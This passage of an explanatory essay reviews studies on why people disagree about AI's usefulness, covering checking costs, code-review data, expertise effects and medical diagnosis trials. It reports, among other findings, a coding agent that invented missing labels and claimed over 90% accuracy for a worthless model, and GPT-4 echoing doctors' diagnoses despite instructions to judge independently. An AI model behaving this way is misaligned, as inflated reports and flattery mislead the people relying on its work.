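It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed since Sonnet 4.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to build maintainers' demands into automatic grading. On some of their tasks, an agent scores zero if it alters the project's existing tests, however good the rest of its work is. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit on all five attempts. But the researchers chose tasks that are hard for current models, so that result can't be compared with METR's.

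Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that benchmark tests often come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular change. They can therefore reject a different solution that is just as good. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. METR found little sign of overly strict tests in its own sample, where only one of 27 problems had a fix that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

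Nor does merging always reflect a second opinion, since the developers in Hua's data merged nearly all of their own pull requests themselves.

### What checking and failure cost

Like the two employees with their expense claims, users who agree on what counts as a success may still disagree about whether the model is worth using. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. A user asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft turns out to be wrong. On average this takes

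drafting time + checking time + failure rate × 60 minutes

In these examples, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and the user redoes it by hand whenever the model fails. If drafting with the model takes 10 minutes, checking takes 15 and the model fails 20% of the time, the average is 10 + 15 + 12 = 37 minutes, and the user saves 23. If checking takes 45 minutes and the model fails 40% of the time, the average is 10 + 45 + 24 = 79 minutes, and the user loses 19. The table also shows the two cases in between.

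| | 20% failures | 40% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to check | 37 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 45 minutes to check | 67 minutes | 79 minutes |

Checking time accounts for 30 of the 42 minutes between the best and worst cases, and the failure rate accounts for the other 12. A user who needs 45 minutes to check would lose time even if a new model cut the failure rate from 40% to 20%. That user would save time only if the model failed less than once in twelve attempts. A user who can check in 15 minutes would still save time at a failure rate of 50%. If these two users argue about whether the model is reliable enough, better data on its failure rate won't settle their disagreement, because each needs a different rate.

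Retrying can be faster than doing the job by hand. If each attempt is independent, the first user needs 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, which takes about 31 minutes instead of 37. But if the model fails on the same tasks every time, as Astra did on six of the computer tasks, each retry adds 25 minutes and the user still has to do the work by hand.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. Some users don't check at all, and this can be sensible. Without a check, the first user's average is 10 minutes plus 20% of the time lost to an unnoticed error. That is less than 37 minutes as long as the error wastes less than 135 minutes. A hobbyist whose script prints the wrong date loses a few minutes and can skip the check. An accountant who files a wrong tax return may lose an eight-hour working day fixing it, which brings the average to 106 minutes per task. Skipping the check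 saves the hobbyist time, but for the accountant it is overreliance. The hobbyist will probably also notice fewer errors, having never looked for them.

### When one person saves time and another checks

In a company, the person who asks a model for a draft often isn't the one who checks it. If a colleague does the checking in the 79-minute case, the author spends 34 minutes on average (10 + 24) instead of 60, and can truthfully say that AI nearly halves their work. Only the colleague has reason to complain, because they spend 45 minutes on a check that hand-written work wouldn't have needed. Together, the two spend 19 minutes more per task than they would without AI.

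Software companies normally have a colleague review each pull request, and three large studies have tracked what happens to this review process when AI produces more code. The researchers could not assign the AI tools at random in any of the studies.

Chen and Stratton applied difference-in-differences to records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some firms.

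In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later mostly Claude Code, whose best available model went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6.

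| | 718 firms | GitHub developers | One company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests with agents | 180% more commits with all tools combined | 109% more pull requests per developer |
| Finished work | No significant increase | 30% more releases | – |
| Human review | Longer, with more revisions | – | Longer, with no more revisions |

(A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request usually contains one or more of them. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.)

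All three found that people produce more code with AI, but their estimates differ greatly. Chen and Stratton measure the effect on a whole firm, including employees who never open the tool, while Demirer and colleagues measure the effect on individuals who have started using it. The 180% also combines the effects of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would inflate the estimate. However, the researchers matched developers on their recent activity, and they found no such jump when they repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

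The company in He and colleagues' study was a very favourable setting for AI because it didn't limit what developers could spend on the tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of that rise to AI, an increase of about 1.5 times, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at roughly 14% to 18%, close to Chen and Stratton's result, but neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their main estimates, developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted AI, so a study that stops after a month or two would measure a much smaller gain than one that continues for a year.

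A target based on pull requests gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

### What happened to review and quality

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by shifting reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The human reviews also became less detailed, with reviewers leaving a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

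Something similar may be happening in open-source projects that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and that the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive users account for most of it.

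At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Chen and Stratton, however, found that a larger share of code needed revision after firms adopted agents.

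The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why their results conflict. He and colleagues compared AI-written code with other code inside one company, so they would miss any change that affected both kinds equally, such as reviewers becoming busier or stricter. Chen and Stratton compared whole firms before and after adoption, so their figures include such changes. The company in He and colleagues' study had also begun to approve some pull requests automatically, which may have avoided revisions that a human reviewer would have requested.

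Despite the lighter review, the company's reverts (pull requests that cancel an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But with heavy AI use, each developer produced about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, along with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. A manager who tracks the revert rate would see no decline in quality, while an engineer who gets called whenever something breaks could be called more often.

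The flat revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is a poor measure of slower damage. If fewer people read the code, fewer will notice that it is hard to maintain, and developers rarely revert a change just because it is clumsy. The analysis also lacked records of failures that customers experienced. Ewerlöf's worry that nobody understands the AI-written code could therefore be right even at a company with a flat revert rate.

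### From code to software that people use

The gains shrink as code gets closer to the customer. Chen and Stratton counted how many work items each firm finished, treating an item as finished once its code was in use. With agents, the number rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also predicted how long each item would take an engineer, and found no sign that firms were taking on bigger items instead.

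Demirer and colleagues found the same narrowing among individual developers, whose commits rose 180% while projects rose 50% and releases 30%. The gap was widest for agents that work alongside the developer, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

They attribute this to the human work that remains after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. A simplified version of their model, with invented equal weights, shows how strong the effect can be:

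output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the researchers' estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for human work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all). If code and human work both start at 1, so does output. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. More code than that adds almost nothing unless people also get more of their own work done. METR's example of the engineer who works three times as fast but produces a little over twice the value follows similar reasoning.

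An increase of 30% in releases does not necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's ceiling of 12% for finished work, because the 30% applies to individuals who adopted AI and the 12% to entire firms, where many people may use it little or not at all. The two figures also count different things, and neither measures how good the software is. A developer with a public project on GitHub can publish a release whenever they like, whereas a firm closes a work item only after colleagues have approved the code and put it into service.

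Customers may see even less of the gain than managers do. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a growing share never finds even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. Meanwhile, Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report finishing in minutes what used to take them a whole day.

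## Whether experts or beginners gain more

Two colleagues can give a model the same task and hold its answer to the same standard, yet gain different amounts from it because one is better at the job. For example, a model may suggest a reply that a new call-centre worker couldn't have written but an experienced colleague would have typed anyway.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier research into three patterns. AI is a leveler if weaker workers gain most from it, an amplifier if stronger workers gain most, and an inhibitor if it holds experts back. Suppose that without AI a beginner settles 10 insurance claims a day and an expert settles 20. A leveler might raise those numbers to 14 and 21, and an amplifier might raise them to 11 and 26. An inhibitor might lower the expert's number to 18. A leveler brings the two people's results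 closer together but can make their opinions of AI differ more, because the beginner settles 40% more claims and the expert only 5% more.

Researchers use "expert" for very different people. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's early-2025 trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Other studies define the stronger group as people who have been at the company for more than a few years, new staff with better customer ratings than their peers, or people who have completed more than half of a degree. These differences alone may explain some of the conflict between studies.

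### Studies in which weaker workers gained most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant used an early GPT model, so the figures don't describe current models. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. In an early version of the analysis, the gain for novice and low-skilled agents was 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

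Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. If so, the best agents had little to gain, because the assistant was suggesting roughly what they already did. A new agent and a veteran could then honestly give opposite reviews of the same suggestions.

The trials of GitHub Copilot at three companies in 2022 and 2023 are weaker evidence that beginners gain more than people often assume. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 4,867 developers and estimated that Copilot increased completed tasks by 26%, but only Microsoft supplied information about experience. At Microsoft, developers newer to the company completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and those who had been there longer completed 13% more. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time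 in five even if experience had no effect on the gain (p = 0.21). Two other measures of coding activity showed the same pattern, but they count parts of the same work, so they aren't independent confirmation.

The dividing line was also low, at the median time at Microsoft, which was between two and four years, so the "long-tenure" group included many people who weren't veterans. Some of them tried Copilot and gave it up, but Cui and colleagues counted as a user anyone who had ever used it, which would make its effect on the long-tenure group look smaller. Newer developers were more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72%) and more likely to keep using it.

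An experiment in Argentina in late 2025 provides more recent and much stronger evidence. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues randomly gave some of 1,174 adults access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a café, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. Participants counted as more educated if they had completed more than half of a university or similar course.

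The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. Zero is the average score of the less educated group without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.24 standard deviations would lift an average participant above nearly 90% of their group. The true effect may be larger, since about 13% of the people barred from using AI seem to have used it anyway.

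A language model graded the answers, and it might have favoured AI-written text. But two economics students also graded a tenth of them without knowing who had used AI, and their scores were close to the model's.

The chat logs help explain the result. Less educated participants got a lot of help from the assistant, and people who relied on it heavily did well even when they put in little effort themselves. More educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better, which may be why a small gap remained.

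Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose a task that required no specialist knowledge, so the advantage that AI mostly erased was in general reasoning and writing, which language models are good at. We can't tell from their experiment whether AI would do the same for the gap between a tax accountant and someone who has never filed a return. A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Brosch and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing that kind of gap. There too, AI improved the work of junior lawyers most while they had access to it.

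### Studies in which stronger workers gained most

In a field experiment, Otis and colleagues gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from an AI assistant. According to Cruces and colleagues, the advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but it helped entrepreneurs who had already been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Otis and colleagues first published the experiment in 2024, so it also used an early model.

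This is the clearest evidence of amplification, because it measures gains against people without the assistant and the weaker group was worse off.

A support agent who receives a good reply can send it, but an entrepreneur has to decide which suggestions suit the business, then find the money and time to carry them out. Stronger entrepreneurs may be better at choosing suggestions, or they may have more money to act on them.

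Studies of programming conflict even when the tools are of a similar age. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), used a classifier to search more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects for AI-written code. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. The Microsoft data suggest the opposite. But Daniotti and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use AI, mostly on work they had also chosen, while Microsoft's developers were employees doing their jobs. The difference between experience levels in the Microsoft data may also be due to chance.

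Brosch and colleagues studied 673 German IT apprentices, whose results fit neither pattern neatly. Apprentices who rated their AI skills above the median generally gained more from ChatGPT, so in that sense it amplified existing skill. Apprentices' gains depended more on whether they said they could use AI effectively than on whether they understood how it works. Their schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. AI also made apprentices more likely to submit an answer at all, especially on the tasks they found hardest without it, so a beginner who would otherwise have submitted nothing has good reason to be impressed by even a mediocre answer.

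The apprentices' overall gain ranged from 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task. Part of it may have come from being online, since the group without ChatGPT had no internet access, as in their vocational exams. But that wouldn't explain why apprentices with better AI skills gained more.

### Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of expertise, has no comparison group. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can therefore count as an expert when describing exactly how a script should reconcile accounts.

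A model also judged from the transcript whether the session succeeded. "Verified success" required hard evidence as well, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the others. These figures adjust for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and the month.

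Novices were also much worse at recovering from problems. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Novices reached verified success in 4% of troubled sessions, and experts in 15%. Someone who can't tell the agent what went wrong will think an error has ended the job, while an expert may hardly remember it.

Having a job in software mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject matters more than being able to program.

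The main problem is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. The signs of expertise included precise instructions and what the user asked Claude to verify. A user who asks Claude to run the tests therefore looks more expert and also leaves a record that the tests passed. A beginner might get equally good code without asking, but the session wouldn't count as a verified success. The expertise rating also depended on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise may contain more confusion, which may make the user look like a novice.

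Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has an interest in the conclusion that its agents reward skilled workers instead of replacing them. The company acknowledges that it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

Even perfect ratings couldn't show who gained more. Suppose that, without AI, novices would succeed at 1% of these tasks and experts at 25%. If their success rates with Claude are 15% and 33%, novices gain 14 percentage points and experts gain 8. Claude would then narrow the gap, though experts would still succeed about twice as often. The data are better evidence of how reliable Claude will seem to different users than of how much it helps them. A novice who fails most of the time will probably call it unreliable, even if they could have done none of the work alone.

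### Studies in which experts did worse

AI can also reduce the quality of experts' work without slowing it down. *Generative AI in Action* reports a trial at Alibaba in early 2024, in which 5,940 support agents worked with or without an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were talented newcomers rather than veterans.

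Those changes look too large. Ratings rose by only 0.04 points across all agents, while a simple average of the changes in the five groups would be roughly 0.15. Agents in the top fifth had probably also been a little lucky with their customers, so their ratings would tend to fall afterwards with or without AI. Comparing them with equally well-rated agents who had no assistant, as the researchers say they did, should remove this effect. The share of customers who came back with the same problem is safer evidence, because the researchers didn't use it to sort the agents. For the top fifth, this share rose by 0.9 percentage points, a small but real increase compared with the overall average of about 38%.

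The best agents used the assistant in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents, and a survey found that they were more sceptical of it, so they were not simply trusting bad suggestions. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several customers at once, but they did not test this by experiment.

Experts can even lose out when other people use AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It used difference-in-differences to compare projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core developers, who maintain the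 projects, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits.

Xu and colleagues think the core developers were busy checking and correcting the extra contributions, which also needed slightly more rework than before. But they compared programming languages rather than Copilot users and non-users, so something else that affected those languages in 2021 could have contributed. The Copilot preview was also far weaker than today's agents, which can review code as well as write it.

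### Twenty professionals and one flawed task

Ma and colleagues show in detail how an expert and a beginner can have different experiences with the same agent. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while doing the same task using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The group included five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers.

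The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on things like meetings and emails. The data did not include whether anyone had left, and the instructions said that dealing with this gap was part of the task.

If a user just pasted in the instructions, the agent tended to invent the missing information in a way that made the prediction worthless, a mistake data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might decide that anyone with few meetings and few emails had left, then train a model to predict departures from meetings and emails. The agent would report an accuracy of 90% or more, but the model would only have learned the agent's own rule and would reveal nothing about who really leaves.

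Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data science skills and experience. They scored the work for completeness and validity, meaning whether the analysis made sense. Afterwards, they tested whether participants understood what they had produced.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
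| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Prototypes with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts more often explored the data first, broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. People who left more decisions to the agent tended to complete more of the task (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match) but understand less of the result (0.73).

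Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid work, but the evidence is thin. The differences in validity were small enough to be due to chance, and only 17 people had done enough to receive a validity score. People who never trained a model also had no score for mistakes in the model, so unfinished work was checked for fewer mistakes. Among the 15 people who did train one, most experts and most novices made the same mistake, leakage, and none of the 11 people whose work contained it noticed. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

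One designer sent the agent two messages, one containing the whole task and one asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. He completed 100% of the task, but afterwards he couldn't explain how the model worked and hadn't realised that the data on departures was missing. One of the data scientists answered every question about his work correctly but completed only 12.5% of the task. He found it harder to go back through something AI had built than to build it himself from scratch.

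Someone in the designer's position could go back to work and say that an agent had done a data scientist's job in half an hour. Someone in the data scientist's position could say that the agent's work was meaningless and that supervising it had taken up all the time. Both would be describing the same model on the same task. (The designer himself was more cautious, and remarked that completing the task was easy but completing it well was another matter.)

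Participants who trusted AI more before the session were much more confident in their results and more satisfied with the agent, but their work was no better. One designer, who was the least comfortable with delegating, completed 63% of the task and rated her confidence at one out of five. Two novices with similar results could therefore disagree about the agent simply because they already disagreed about AI.

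Participants also sometimes misjudged how closely they supervised the agent. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually are when they work with AI. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved during the session than they had said, and none was more involved. Experts' ratings were about right on average. The unfamiliar task may have made novices hand over more than usual, but the mismatch is still a reason to be careful with users who say that they always check the output.

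Expertise didn't help people who didn't use it. One expert split the work among three agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the results. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses, since they studied only 20 people at one company. The half-hour time limit also matters, because the careful experts might have finished if they'd had an afternoon. Job applicants had several days for the same test, though without AI. The study doesn't show whether the experts' work would have been better than the novices' if they had finished.

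### When each pattern should appear

A small extension of the earlier equation shows that one model can be a leveler, an amplifier or an inhibitor. Let m again be how often the model is right and h how often the person would be right alone. Someone who can't recognise errors and accepts everything succeeds as often as the model does:

success = m

Someone who recognises every error accepts the model's right answers and falls back on their own work for the rest:

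success = m + (1 − m) × h

Suppose a beginner would complete 20% of tasks alone and an expert 70%, and that their successes don't depend on which tasks the model gets right. The table shows their success rates with AI and the change in percentage points.

| How often the model is right | Who recognises errors | Beginner | Expert | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Nobody | 60% (+40) | 60% (−10) | Leveler and inhibitor |
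| 60% | Only the expert | 60% (+40) | 88% (+18) | Leveler |
| 10% | Only the expert | 10% (−10) | 73% (+3) | Amplifier |
| 30% for the beginner, 80% for the expert | Only the expert | 30% (+10) | 94% (+24) | Amplifier |

Experts can gain less than beginners from a model even when they are better at recognising its errors. In the example, the expert has perfect judgement and the beginner has none, yet with a model that is right 60% of the time, the beginner gains over twice as much because they had more room to improve. With these numbers, the expert gains more only if the model is right less than about 29% of the time, or if it works better for the expert than for the beginner. It might work better for experts because they describe the problem more precisely.

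The Argentine experiment looks like the case in which the model is usually right and less skilled people have the most room to improve. In the Kenyan one, the advice may often have been wrong for the business without weaker entrepreneurs noticing. That is a guess, because an average effect on profits doesn't show how good the advice was. Anthropic's data are consistent with the model working better for experts, whose instructions led Claude to do more than twice as much per message. But the data don't include sessions from people working alone, so they also fit several other explanations.

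### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-supported explanation is that AI helps most when it supplies something the worker lacks. In randomized experiments in Argentina and at Alibaba, people who did worse without AI gained more from it. But the same results would be expected if people near the top of a scale had little room to rise. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by giving some people help only with writing and others help only with analysis, then comparing who gained from each.

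Differences in how well workers can see the model's errors could plausibly explain who gains more, but the evidence is indirect. Ma and colleagues also had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing the text with the numbers. For example, no one noticed that the text explained what a negative relationship would mean when the results showed practically no relationship. How easy an error is to see therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the person. To test whether this decides who gains more, researchers would have to make the same errors easier to see for some participants and harder for others.

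Time limits might also matter. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) followed 36 students on a data science course in spring 2025, using Gemini in Google's programming notebook. In a class exercise that allowed about 15 minutes per task, students with more technical experience did significantly better than the others without AI. With AI, the difference was no longer significant. In later assignments that students completed over two weeks with AI, technical experience predicted higher grades again.

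AI may narrow the gap between beginners and experts when time is short and widen it when there is plenty. A beginner would get most of the benefit from the first answer, while an expert with more time could keep improving it. But every student could use AI on the longer assignments, so we don't know how large the gap would have been without it. It might have been larger, in which case AI narrowed the gap there too. The assignments also used different data and asked for more work than the class exercise. The effect of time is therefore a conjecture, and testing it would require randomly assigning both AI access and time limits.

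### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

Studies also disagree about which kind of expertise matters.

| | What went with better results or larger gains | What mattered little or not at all | Compared with people without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expertise in the task | Having a software job | No |
| Ma and colleagues (students) | Technical experience | Self-rated AI experience | Not for the longer assignments |
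| Brosch and colleagues | Self-rated AI skills | Earlier schooling | Yes |
| Anand and Idan | Skill in questioning the model and checking its answers | Grades and prior knowledge | Yes |

The studies without a comparison group find that knowing the subject matters, while those with one find that skill with AI matters. Both findings may be right. People who know a subject well would do better work with or without AI, so expertise will predict good results even if it has no influence on how much AI adds. Skill with AI helps only people who have AI, so it affects how much they gain from it. An expert and a beginner who is skilled with AI could both be satisfied with a model, the expert because the results are good and the beginner because their own are much better than before.

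The evidence that subject knowledge doesn't affect the gain is still weak. All the apprentices were in the final year of similar training, so they probably didn't differ much in what they knew, and earlier schooling is a poor measure of subject knowledge. In the study by Anand and Idan, everyone was learning something new.

The two kinds of expertise also overlap in how researchers measure them. Anand and Idan define "AI interaction competence" as the ability to state a goal clearly, interpret uncertain answers and refine them. Anthropic rates subject expertise by how precisely users give instructions, what they ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it, which are nearly the same behaviours. Someone who knows what a correct set of accounts looks like will find all of these easier, even with little practice using AI.

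Practice with AI doesn't guarantee skill in using it. Most of the students rated their AI experience fairly highly, but it did not predict their grades. A 90-minute demonstration seems to have improved how they wrote prompts, but probably wasn't enough to teach them to evaluate the answers. An overview of prompting likewise didn't help the consultants with the misleading brand task. Brosch and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which training people to use a particular AI tool made them use it more and gain more from it. The results may differ because of what the training covered, since a better prompt is little help to someone who can't tell whether the answer is right.

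## How the arrangement of work changes the result

Two hospitals could buy the same model, train their doctors equally well and still disagree about whether it helps, for example if one has doctors consult the model before they form an opinion and the other has them consult it afterwards. A workflow is the order and division of work between person and model, including who checks what and when. Some of the best evidence on workflows comes from medicine, because medical researchers usually record who saw what and when.

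### GPT-4 with doctors and without them

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been public. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as a blood test. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

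The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, its median score was 92%. GPT-4 alone beat the doctors without it by an estimated 16 points (2 to 30). The estimated gain from giving doctors access to GPT-4 was therefore about an eighth of GPT-4's advantage over them.

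One person could cite this trial as proof that AI diagnoses better than doctors, and another as proof that it is nearly useless to them. The trial offers limited evidence for either claim. The 92% comes from three attempts at six cases. Of the 19 points available per case, 15 were for the three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A model can write full lists of findings in seconds, so the scoring may have favoured it over doctors with limited time. Clinicians had also picked out and summarised the important facts of each case, which a patient who consults a chatbot has to do alone.

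Surprisingly, doctors with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used it, so they didn't ignore it. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors wrote less effective prompts than the researchers did. Nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

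### Whose opinion comes first

A year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring to test whether the order of opinions matters. The researchers customised GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors who answered first could then revise their answers.

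| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors who answered first, before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Whether doctors saw the AI's opinion first or second made little difference to their total score. Those who saw it first scored an estimated 3 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. Their advantage was larger, at 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient. That was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result is promising but not firm.

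The trial had no separate group working without AI. The rise from 75% to 82% is for the same doctors before and after using AI, so some of it may have come from looking at the case again. The comparison between 75% and 85% is more reliable because the trial assigned doctors to the two groups at random. But the doctors who answered before using AI knew they could change their answers later, and may have put less effort into the first attempt.

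Among doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A doctor who remembers a case where the score fell could reasonably be wary of the tool, even if it had helped more often than it hurt.

Asking the doctor first also changed what the AI said. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the chat with the case. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4 included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't, it included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. Doctors who thought they were getting a second opinion were therefore often seeing their own diagnoses repeated. Sending GPT-4 the case first, without the doctor's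 answers, should prevent this, though the trial didn't test that.

GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, with a median of 92% in the earlier one and 89.5% in the later one. But doctors using it had a median of 76% in the earlier trial and averaged 82% to 85% in the later one. The way they used it may explain the improvement. In the later trial, a member of the research team showed doctors how to paste in the entire case, so GPT-4 nearly always had all the facts. Its instructions also made it state where it disagreed with the doctor.

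However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to one trial or the other. The doctors in the later trial had more practice with AI (39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16%), and different people graded their answers. The randomized evidence is about the order of opinions. A better workflow may plausibly have preserved GPT-4's advantage, but that claim rests on comparing different groups of doctors.

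Training is another possible remedy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites recent evidence that doctors' gains may depend on structured training in AI or on a collaborative workflow, rather than on access alone. Everett and colleagues' trial can't separate the two effects, because every doctor got both the demonstration and the customised model.

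### Seeing an answer or the reasons for it

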